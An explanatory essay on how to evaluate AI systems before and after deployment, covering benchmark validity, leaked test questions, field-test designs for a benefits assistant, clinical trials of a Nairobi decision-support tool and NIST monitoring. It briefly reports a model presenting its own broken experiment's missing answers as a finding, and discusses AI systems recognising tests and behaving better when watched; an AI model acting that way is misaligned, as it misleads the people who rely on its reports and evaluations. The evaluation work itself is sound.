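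METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 changes written by five models for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it.) The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and this time accepted only 68%.

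METR treated that 68% as the best score anyone could expect from such reviewers and divided the models' results by it, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the test pass rate. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

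Like Spearman's correction, METR's adjustment depends on assumptions, in this case that all the human changes were good and that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. The 68% is also uncertain. It is based on 47 reviews, so its 95% interval is about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But even at 54%, a gap of about 15 points would remain, so the main finding holds.

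The tests were much better at predicting rejection. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. A buyer could have used this benchmark to reject products but not to approve them.

METR doesn't conclude that AI programmers can't meet maintainers' standards. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and try again, and newer models have replaced all five. METR (2025) had also concluded in an earlier review that automatic scoring may overestimate how well agents do real work. That review covered 18 tasks and one model, but the tasks were much larger, with human solutions changing over 500 lines on average, compared with 17 in the later study.

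A test designer can narrow the gap by building the maintainers' standards into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from the coding-tool company Cognition, describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, along with the rules for deciding whether a solution was fit to merge. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and more rules. Some of the rules cover work that the request doesn't mention, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. A solution that breaks an essential rule scores zero.

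Cognition published scores for eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.94, but Claude Opus 5.5 fell by 9 points, from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Kimi K3 fell by more than 26, from 44.2% to 17.7%. The average drop was 20 points. Subtracting that average from the version 1.1 scores would have given estimates about 11 points too low for Opus 5.5 and more than 6 points too high for Kimi K3.

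Both versions are tests, and a high score on the newer one wouldn't show what happens to the code after a project adopts it. Epoch AI's review, *FrontierCode 1.1*, gives version 1.1 the verdict "Not enough info". Maintainers' past decisions have faults too. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and an automated audit found a security hole in one accepted change. Outcomes measured in real use can therefore need as much checking as the test does.

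### Benchmark scores and office work

Epoch AI has also tested AI models on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against its requirements for employees, and a score of 100% meant that it could hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

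Despite the 65% score, Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task, because meeting most of the requirements doesn't make up for failing an important one. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. An answer about benefits likewise fails if it leaves out the one relevant exception.

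Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But on the hand-graded work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In October, their predecessors had also been close on the index, but had tied on the work.

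A combined score can also hide differences between its component benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the combined index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A buyer who used the index to choose a model for programming would have picked the wrong one.

The 17-point gap is a rough estimate, because hand grading limits the number of tasks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, 11 tasks would give a standard error of 7.5 points, and a gap of 17 would be barely statistically significant. Automating the grading would allow more tasks, but Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

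### Tests that predicted well

One of Epoch's tasks, making a basic chart, did lead to real use. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed the task from the set, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. The trial task was almost the same as the real one, and Epoch judged both by the same standard. Adoption is weaker evidence than a count of the charts that staff still have to redo, but it suggests that a test can predict performance in use when the test task is this similar to the real one.

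Car crash tests have a longer record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, drives a barrier into the side of a car and rates the protection as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) compared these ratings with deaths on US roads. When cars were hit on the driver's side, drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, after allowing for differences such as the driver's age and the car's weight. The test works partly because a barrier and a truck damage a car in similar ways, and because injuries to a dummy are close to the outcome that matters. The 70% figure only compares cars with each other, so a buyer can't work out from a good rating how likely the driver is to die.

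### Different questions, products and outcomes

A test can be accurate for every type of question and still predict overall performance in use badly. Suppose 320 of the vendor's 400 questions were tidy and 80 were vague, and the assistant gave acceptable answers to 314 of the tidy ones (98.1%) and 72 of the vague ones (90%), for the same total of 386. If half the public's questions are vague, the expected share of acceptable answers in use is the average of those two rates, about 94.1%, which is below the requirement.

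The agency can do this reweighting before any field test if its existing website or phone records show what people ask. The new figure is less precise, with a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 0.9, because half of its weight rests on only 80 questions. Adding vague questions to the test would make the figure more precise. Reweighting cannot account for types of questions the test left out, such as those from a claimant who changes their story halfway through a conversation.

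The tested product may also differ from the one in use, sometimes for good reasons. When OpenAI compared how often GPT-6 Astra and other companies' models misbehaved on computer tasks, it ran them all with the same generic software and switched off protections that its customers normally have, such as automatic review. This made the comparison fairer, but the results don't give the failure rate of the product customers use. OpenAI says Astra did better with the default protections on. In other cases the tested version performs better than the public one, for instance when a vendor tests with a slower and more careful setting than it can afford to offer the public.

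The test may also measure the wrong outcome. If graders reward completeness, a vendor can raise its score by making every answer longer. Caseworkers would accept the longer answers because everything in them is correct, but claimants might stop reading before they reached the deadline in the last paragraph. The agency would notice the problem only if it checked how many claimants met the deadline.

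### Leaked questions

A system that has seen the test questions in training can score well by remembering the answers. Suppose an assistant gives acceptable answers to 94% of new questions, but 80 of the 400 test questions have leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. Its expected score is 95.2%, enough to clear a 95% pass mark. Leaks can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where benchmarks are often published.

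Leaked problems helped end SWE-bench Verified's time as a leading benchmark. Baker (2026) recounts in *Passing tests are not enough* that OpenAI argued on 23 February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measured progress among the best models. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so readers can't tell from a score alone whether it is too high or too low. METR's check found valid changes rejected for only one problem in 27, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of nearly 20%, and OpenAI may have found more faulty tests because it audited harder problems.

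An evaluator can check for leaks by writing new questions in the same way as the originals and comparing the assistant's scores on the two sets. A much lower score on the new set may indicate a leak, but the new questions could simply be harder. Caseworkers can answer both sets to test for this. If they do about equally well on both and the assistant does worse on the new one, a leak is more likely.

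Keeping the test questions secret from the start is better. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which tests models on data withheld from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, outside researchers can contribute datasets, and developers can choose to submit their models. The first tests cover models that handle images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety.

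Keeping test data secret prevents only one kind of error. NIST warns that AITE's early results don't predict performance in all real-world uses, since the first version has few datasets, and that publishing a result isn't an endorsement of the product. The agency's own secret test would have the same limit. If staff wrote all the questions in the style of an official leaflet, the score would still be little guide to how well the system answers claimants who type "they stopped my money".

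Secret questions can also leak through testing. If the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every question the agency asks, including the private set the agency reruns to detect changes. The contract should forbid the vendor from training on these questions or adjusting the product to suit them. The agency should also replace some of the questions each time, while keeping enough old ones to compare results with earlier rounds.

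### Systems that recognise a test

Some products behave differently when they detect a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

An AI system may learn to recognise tests without being programmed to. Language models sometimes remark during a task that it looks like a test. Such a remark doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. But if a system suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave outside the test.

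For the benefits assistant, the risk depends on what the agency is testing. There is no obvious reason why a system would calculate housing benefit more carefully when a case looks like a test. The concern is greater for red teaming, where testers want to know whether the assistant keeps to its restrictions when nobody seems to be checking.

Testers can make a test harder for a system to recognise by using real questions with the personal details removed, keeping the spelling mistakes, and submitting the questions through the ordinary website. These steps are worth taking in any case because they make the questions more representative. They can't prove that the system didn't recognise the test, since it may do so without mentioning it in its output. Removing personal details can also leave gaps that reveal the test.

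The agency can then compare the test answers with the answers claimants get to similar questions. If the real answers are clearly worse, the test score is too high, whether because the system recognised the test, the test questions leaked or they differed from the claimants' questions. The agency needs further tests to find the cause, but it already has enough evidence to refuse the product or raise the pass mark. If the real answers are just as good, the agency can be more confident about how the system handles ordinary questions. The comparison is much weaker evidence about rare situations in which the system might have a reason to behave differently, because a few hundred real conversations may not include any.

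## Running a field test

The agency eventually has to let some claimants use the assistant to find out whether they get acceptable answers, and a few will get wrong ones. It can limit the harm by starting with tests in which claimants don't see the assistant's answers, then widening access gradually, only as long as the results are good enough.

### Designs from least to most exposure

In a replay, the agency gives the assistant questions from last year's chat logs and has caseworkers grade the answers. The questions are real, but a replay works well only for the opening message, because the claimant's later messages were replies to a member of staff.

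In silent running, which engineers call shadow mode, staff answer live questions as usual while the assistant drafts answers that no claimant sees. This shows how the assistant handles current questions, rules and traffic, and caseworkers can compare its drafts with what staff told the same people. It can't show what claimants would have done with the drafts.

In a supervised pilot, a caseworker reads each draft and then sends it, corrects it or writes a new one. The agency can now see from claimants' reactions whether they understand the assistant's wording. Because the caseworker filters what claimants receive, the agency should also keep and grade the original drafts. It can plant errors in some drafts to measure how many a tired caseworker misses, with software that blocks those drafts from being sent if the caseworker approves them.

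In a staged release, the assistant serves visitors without anyone checking it, but only a limited share of them, say 1%, then 5%, then 25%. This measures how often the assistant fails when nobody is correcting it. Without a control group, it can't show whether people do better than they would have on the phone.

A randomised trial can show that. Chance decides who gets the assistant and who gets the existing service, so any difference in correct payments, beyond what luck would produce, is the assistant's effect. (When a trial compares people working with and without AI, evaluators call the effect uplift. NIST has draft guidance on measuring it, SP 2400-801, open for comment until 22 February 2027.)

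An audit of live records continues after full release, with caseworkers grading a random sample of transcripts each month. Over a year, this covers far more conversations than any pilot and can detect gradual changes, but by then every claimant depends on the assistant.

| Design | Main cost | Who is at risk | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Grading, and removing personal details | Past claimants, if their data leak | Accuracy is clearly below the requirement |
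| Silent running | Connecting the assistant to live systems | Claimants whose data pass through it | Drafts are clearly worse than staff answers |
| Supervised pilot | A caseworker's time for every answer | Claimants whose caseworker misses an error | Caseworkers approve too many planted errors |
| Staged release | Grading fast enough to inform the next step | The share of claimants with access | Bad answers reach a limit set in advance |
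| Randomised trial | Many participants and months of follow-up | Whichever group gets the worse service | A safety board sees serious harm |
| Audit of live records | Permanent grading staff | Every user | A bad month triggers a return to staff answers |

The agency should write its stopping rules before it sees any results. Suppose the first stage of the release yields one graded answer from each of 200 claimants, and the agency will stop the test if 16 or more are unacceptable. An assistant that just meets the 95% requirement would be stopped by chance about 4% of the time, and one with 88% acceptable answers would be stopped about 97% of the time. Applying a similar rule every day would cause more false alarms, so the plan should also set when the agency will check the results. If the agency has decided that a type of failure is unacceptable at any frequency, a single instance should pause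 the test.

### Choosing what to measure

The agency can test the 95% requirement without a comparison group, but it may need one to decide whether to buy. If its phone staff give acceptable answers 91% of the time, an assistant at 93% would fail the requirement but still improve on what claimants get now. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) likewise allows for control conditions in the field sessions of its ARIA programme. The agency also has to name its main outcome in advance. If it measures ten outcomes and picks one afterwards, it will probably find one that looks good by chance.

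Caseworkers can't grade everything, so they need a random sample of all conversations, including the ones that claimants abandoned. They may want to look harder where trouble is likely. Say an automated grader flags 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and caseworkers grade 200 flagged ones and 200 others. They find that 30% of the flagged sample and 3% of the rest are unacceptable. The overall failure rate is then

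$$0.1 \times 30\% + 0.9 \times 3\% = 5.7\%$$

Pooling the 400 grades without weighting them would have given 16.5%. The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 400 conversations drawn entirely at random, but the agency gets 66 bad answers to learn from instead of about 23.

Each subgroup needs its own sample. If 30 of 300 conversations come from people whose first language isn't English, and two of those 30 go wrong, the true failure rate for that group could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%. The agency should choose the groups that matter before the test, then collect extra conversations from each.

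How long the test should run depends on the claim being tested, which covers April to June. A test in February would miss the April change in benefit rates and the questions that follow. A test of whether claimants receive the right payment has to last until the payments arrive.

### Many conversations from the same people

Ten conversations with each of 30 claimants provide less information than 300 conversations with different people, because someone with an unusual case may run into the same trouble every time. The within-user correlation $\rho$ measures how alike one person's conversations are. If 5% of conversations go wrong and $\rho$ is 0.1, a claimant who has had one bad conversation has a 14.5% chance of a problem in any other ($0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95$).

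With $k$ users and $m$ conversations each, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single conversation's result. The part in brackets is the design effect. Here it is $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, so the 300 conversations are worth $300/1.9 \approx 158$ independent ones. At 95% acceptable, the standard error is 1.7 points instead of 1.3.

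| Users | Conversations each | Total | Equivalent independent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 158 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 275 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 250 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

However long the test runs, 30 users cannot provide more than $30/0.1 = 300$ conversations' worth of information about claimants in general. Uneven use reduces the information further. If five of the 30 have 40 conversations each and the other 25 have four each, the total is still 300 but the equivalent number falls to about 81. Recruiting more people is therefore usually better than running the test for longer.

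### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. As a clinical officer fills in the patient's record, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but doesn't have to follow.

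Penda's staff first reviewed 100 cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could assess, which is still consistent with a harm rate as high as about 3%. Then, from 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and ran it silently for the others. The comparison covered nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. Penda treated February as an induction period, in which it adjusted the prompts and fixed delays that only appeared under real traffic.

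A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors:

| Type of error | Reduction, March–April (95% interval) | Reduction during induction |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% (22% to 41%) | 17% |
| Choosing tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 6%, not significant |
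| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 4%, not significant |

In absolute terms, there was about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits, a large benefit that came from the software and the coaching together. Early in the induction period, clinicians with the tool finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red warning unresolved, about the same as the silent group. Penda then coached them and showed each one how they ranked against their colleagues, and the figure fell to 20%. A clinic that bought the software without the coaching might see results closer to those from the induction period.

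The physicians who graded the visits also worked only from the notes, without seeing the patients. By the end, clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit and the others about 490. If a clinician asked about allergies but didn't write it down, a grader would see an omission, so some of the improvement in history-taking may be better record-keeping. The graders agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29, but random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

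Patients reported little difference. Only 39% answered a follow-up call about eight days after the visit. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a gap that could easily be chance. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and chose the physicians who graded the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. None of this makes the results wrong, but a buyer would want someone else to repeat the test.

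### The later trial

A second team did so within days, in a trial sponsored by the health nonprofit PATH, which had announced the trial's aims in March (PATH, 2025). Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits but had no role in the design or analysis, though some Penda staff co-wrote both papers.

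The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, emergency care or a missed diagnosis. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently judged each reported case without knowing the patient's group, and a third decided if they disagreed. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

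The same physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and found that the diagnoses and treatment plans were clearly better. Both results are sound, and a reader's impression depends on which comes first. The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* refers only to the decisions.

Several things could explain why better plans didn't clearly lead to healthier patients. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement, and Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Clustering patients by clinician reduced the trial's power further. They assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, so their planned 9,000 patients gave only as much information as 6,000 independent patients. With groups that large,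 a within-clinician correlation of less than 0.006 is enough to produce that design effect.

This time Penda also offered no extra incentives to use the tool. In 1,000 reviewed cases with red warnings, clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5%, although the physicians considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. The control group may have been unusually good, too. Korom and colleagues had seen clinicians learn from the tool and make fewer mistakes even before a warning appeared. Penda has only about a hundred clinical officers, and the trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some of the control group had probably just spent 11 weeks using the tool.

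The benefits agency could get the same result, with more acceptable answers but no measurable change in payments. The assistant would pass because the agency's requirement is about answers, but the agency still wouldn't know whether the assistant is worth the money.

### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. Each programmer listed real tasks from a software project they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of the 246 tasks. When allowed AI, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

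The programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or proposed changes, and AI can increase both even when no more work gets done.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Screen recordings showed them spending less time writing code and more time prompting, waiting and checking the output. The projects were large and had strict standards, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. It is also weak evidence about today's much stronger tools. Still, it shows that experienced users can be wrong about whether a tool helps them, which is a good reason not to rely on a satisfaction survey.

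METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the follow-up figures unreliable, partly because some programmers and tasks are missing from them. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

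Held-back tasks can distort the result. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% of the total time. If the programmer withholds three of the five that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 14%.

METR therefore thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. That seems likely, but it assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI helps with, and in 2025 they misjudged whether it helped at all. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates the overall speed-up at 6% in the data as collected and 20% after filling in the missing tasks and people with deliberately generous values. Technical workers gave a far higher figure in a survey published in May, estimating that AI had doubled the value of their work (METR, 2026).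 METR doubts that the gain was this large, and its staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Assigning fixed tasks would stop programmers from choosing their own, but the tasks would be less realistic. Randomly assigning each programmer to work either with or without AI on every task would also stop them from listing tasks selectively, but even fewer people might agree to work without AI at all.

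The agency has an easier job because claimants' questions arrive whether or not there is a trial. It can randomly assign each person to a group on arrival, keep them in that group if they return, and count everyone in their assigned group, including those who gave up on the assistant and phoned instead. Statisticians call this way of counting an intention-to-treat analysis. Leaving out the people who gave up could make the assistant look better than it is, because its failures with them would not be counted.

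### Other ways a field test can mislead

Relying on volunteers can bias the results of a staged release as well as those of a trial. Claimants who click "try our new assistant" are probably more comfortable with computers than those who don't, so the agency should offer the assistant to randomly chosen visitors and compare everyone who was offered it, whether or not they accepted, with everyone who wasn't.

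People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Some of METR's programmers said they used AI more than usual because of the experiment, though they slowed down about as much as the others. Caseworkers who know the agency is measuring them may check every figure during a supervised pilot, then stop six months later. Planting errors throughout the pilot would show whether they are already becoming less careful.

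Users often don't notice mistakes. At Penda, patients whose medication the graders considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who got only appropriate medication (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that these patients felt they had got what they came for. A clinic that judged its care by how few patients went elsewhere would have wrongly rated the inappropriate prescribing as better.

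Counting complaints has the same weakness. Optional ratings can mislead in either direction. Penda's clinicians rated only 12.5% of the tool's responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were favourable. Memorable successes are also a poor measure. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Her account is a good reason to want such a tool, but it doesn't show how often the tool catches or misses problems.

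Updating the assistant during a test can mix results from two versions. Penda handled this sensibly by making its changes during the induction period and analysing the later weeks separately. The agency should ask the vendor to freeze the assistant, record the version with every answer, and start a new count if an urgent fix is necessary. It should also check who has access. In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some clinicians in the control group.

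A field test may miss rare harms. Only 31 of the patients in the main analysis died or went to hospital, and detecting a modest difference in such events would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool had caused harm, but warn against treating this as proof that the two groups were equally safe.

### Experimenting on the public

A claimant who needs money for rent hasn't volunteered to test software and may feel unable to refuse, so it is fair to call a field test an experiment on such people. Releasing the assistant without a field test is also an experiment, but it involves more people and nobody counts the errors.

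That reply works only if the agency would otherwise release the assistant. The agency could also decide not to buy it, and then nobody would be at risk. A field test is therefore justified only once the assistant has done well in replay and silent running, and only if there is real doubt about whether claimants would be better off with it. If the agency already knows that the assistant is worse than its staff, it has no good reason to expose anyone to it.

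The agency should get any legal permission it needs, tell claimants that they are using an AI system, and let them reach a person as quickly as before. It should also promise to repair any damage. A benefits agency is well placed to do this because it can find the people who got a wrong answer, contact them and pay them what they lost.

The two Kenyan studies protected patients differently. In the earlier one, an ethics committee decided that Penda's general consent form was enough. In the later trial, patients or their guardians gave written consent, and an independent safety board carried out an early review after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. The later trial's stricter protections suit the agency better when it begins an unsupervised release, because the assistant will then advise claimants directly, with no clinician in between.

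Holding a tool back can also do harm. Two patients died during the earlier study, one in each group. In the silent group, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had raised several red warnings that nobody could see. An infant in the AI group died early in the induction period, when warnings weren't reliably visible. Hiding the warnings looks wrong in hindsight, though Penda didn't yet know whether acting on them improved care, and about 40% of visits in the silent group ended with a red one. The agency could reduce this problem by having a caseworker check any silent draft that contradicts the staff answer on something serious the same day.

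### Monitoring after release

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers to describe what makes monitoring difficult. Its findings are largely a collection of practitioners' remarks, so they don't show how common each difficulty is. Most of the difficulties would apply to the benefits assistant.

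The right answer is often late, expensive or unavailable. While the agency waits for payment records, it has to rely on caseworkers' grades. Grading 400 answers a month at two minutes each takes about 13 hours, which is manageable for an agency, though longer conversations would take more time.

Performance can also drift. To narrow down the cause of a falling score, the agency can compare scores on its monthly sample of live answers with scores on its private set of repeated questions. If both fall, the assistant has probably changed. If only the live score falls, claimants may be asking harder or different questions, and the agency should look at what is new.

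The records needed to investigate a bad answer may be scattered across several systems. The agency's website holds the conversation, the vendor's search component holds the passages it found, and a cloud provider may hold the model's settings. Unless all three use the same reference number for a conversation, nobody can reconstruct what happened. The contract should require a shared number, because a vendor may have little reason to add one later.

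Transcripts about disability and income are sensitive, and removing names doesn't always make them anonymous, since times and other details can identify a person. Some workshop participants struggled to keep up with vendors' frequent new features, which they wanted to check against their own policies before switching them on. One said that getting approval for a field study could take months, even when the study was exempt from the rules on human subjects. An agency that seeks approval for each design separately could spend longer waiting than testing, so it should submit the whole sequence at once, along with the conditions for moving from one stage to the next.

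Rao and colleagues also heard that organisations may have no plan for dealing with problems found through monitoring. The agency needs to decide before launch who can switch the assistant off outside office hours and who will then answer claimants' questions.

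## Combining expert and field results into one decision

The agency may now have a benchmark score, a review by caseworkers, a red-team report and a field test, and their results may differ. Some of the differences will come from the assistant and the rest from the methods, because each method affects the scores in its own way. The agency needs to separate the two before it combines the results.

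### Separating the system from the method

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a "trait-method unit", meaning that its score depends partly on the trait the tester wants to measure and partly on the procedure. To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table.

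Suppose a regulator measures the accuracy and clarity of many benefits assistants, first by expert review and then by users' ratings in a field test. The correlations across assistants might look like this, with reliabilities in brackets:

| | Accuracy, experts | Clarity, experts | Accuracy, users | Clarity, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, experts | (0.85) | | | |
| Clarity, experts | 0.58 | (0.85) | | |
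| Accuracy, users | 0.45 | 0.18 | (0.85) | |
| Clarity, users | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | (0.85) |

Expert and user ratings of the same trait correlate moderately (0.45), which Campbell and Fiske call convergent validity. This correlation should be higher than the one between expert and user ratings of different traits (0.18), and it is. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method (0.58), but it is lower. Experts' accuracy ratings of an assistant therefore predict their own clarity ratings better than they predict users' accuracy ratings.

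The table also shows the size of the method's effect. Accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.58 within a method and 0.18 across methods. If the two methods have nothing in common and their effects add to those of the traits, the method accounts for the difference, 0.40 of the variance. The trait accounts for 0.45 and random error for the remaining 0.15. Almost half of the test's reliability of 0.85 therefore comes from the method.

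Campbell and Fiske found the same problem throughout the psychology of their time. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

AI benchmarks have a similar problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability. Some benchmarks agreed more because they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than because they covered the same concept. The accuracy score from BBQ, often the only bias measure that developers report for new commercial models, ranked models more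 like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because developers may mean different things by a word such as "bias". Campbell and Fiske's design requires measuring every concept by every method, which Desai and colleagues couldn't do. Still, a buyer with two good safety scores shouldn't assume that one confirms the other.

An agency with only one product can calculate the same table across conversations instead of across assistants. Caseworkers and claimants would each rate the accuracy and clarity of the same few hundred conversations. If claimants' two ratings rise and fall together regardless of how the caseworkers rate the conversations, the claimants' "accuracy" rating probably measures general satisfaction. The agency should then leave it out of its evidence on accuracy.

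### NIST's combined risk score

NIST has tried to combine expert and field results in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, ARIA 0.1, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application did one or more of three tasks: planning trips, planning meals and discussing television series without giving away the plot. Seven annotators marked 508 dialogues.

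The pilot had three testing levels: model testing, red teaming and field testing. Model testing uses scripted prompts to confirm an application's claimed capabilities, according to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024). NIST published example risk scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Total |
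|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trips | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each total equals the highest of the three scores. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) confirms this rule and calls the structure a measurement tree. Individual marks are at the bottom, means or medians summarise them above, and the maximum of the three levels is at the top.

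Taking the maximum score is cautious, because a good result in one test can't hide a bad one in another. But it also tends to select scores that are too high by chance. If an application's true risk were 3 at every level and each score had a typical error of 0.5, the maximum would average about 3.4. A fourth test would raise that average to about 3.5, even if the application hadn't changed.

Application C shows how a single total can leave a disagreement between test methods unresolved. It scored 6.30 on eight scripted prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, one of which asked for them "the more raw, the better", and 2.80 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high score comes from small samples. They suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts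 may not resemble real meal planning. A buyer should take the 6.30 seriously if users missed problems, but the 2.80 is a better guide if the prompts were unrealistic. The average of the three levels, 4.16, would be wrong in both cases.

The detailed scores for superfluous information also suggest a strong method effect, because they seem to depend almost entirely on the testing level. All three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. They came from different models and did different tasks, so they are unlikely to have been this similar in this respect. Part of the reason may be that the whole pilot had only 65 annotations in this category, from two annotators.

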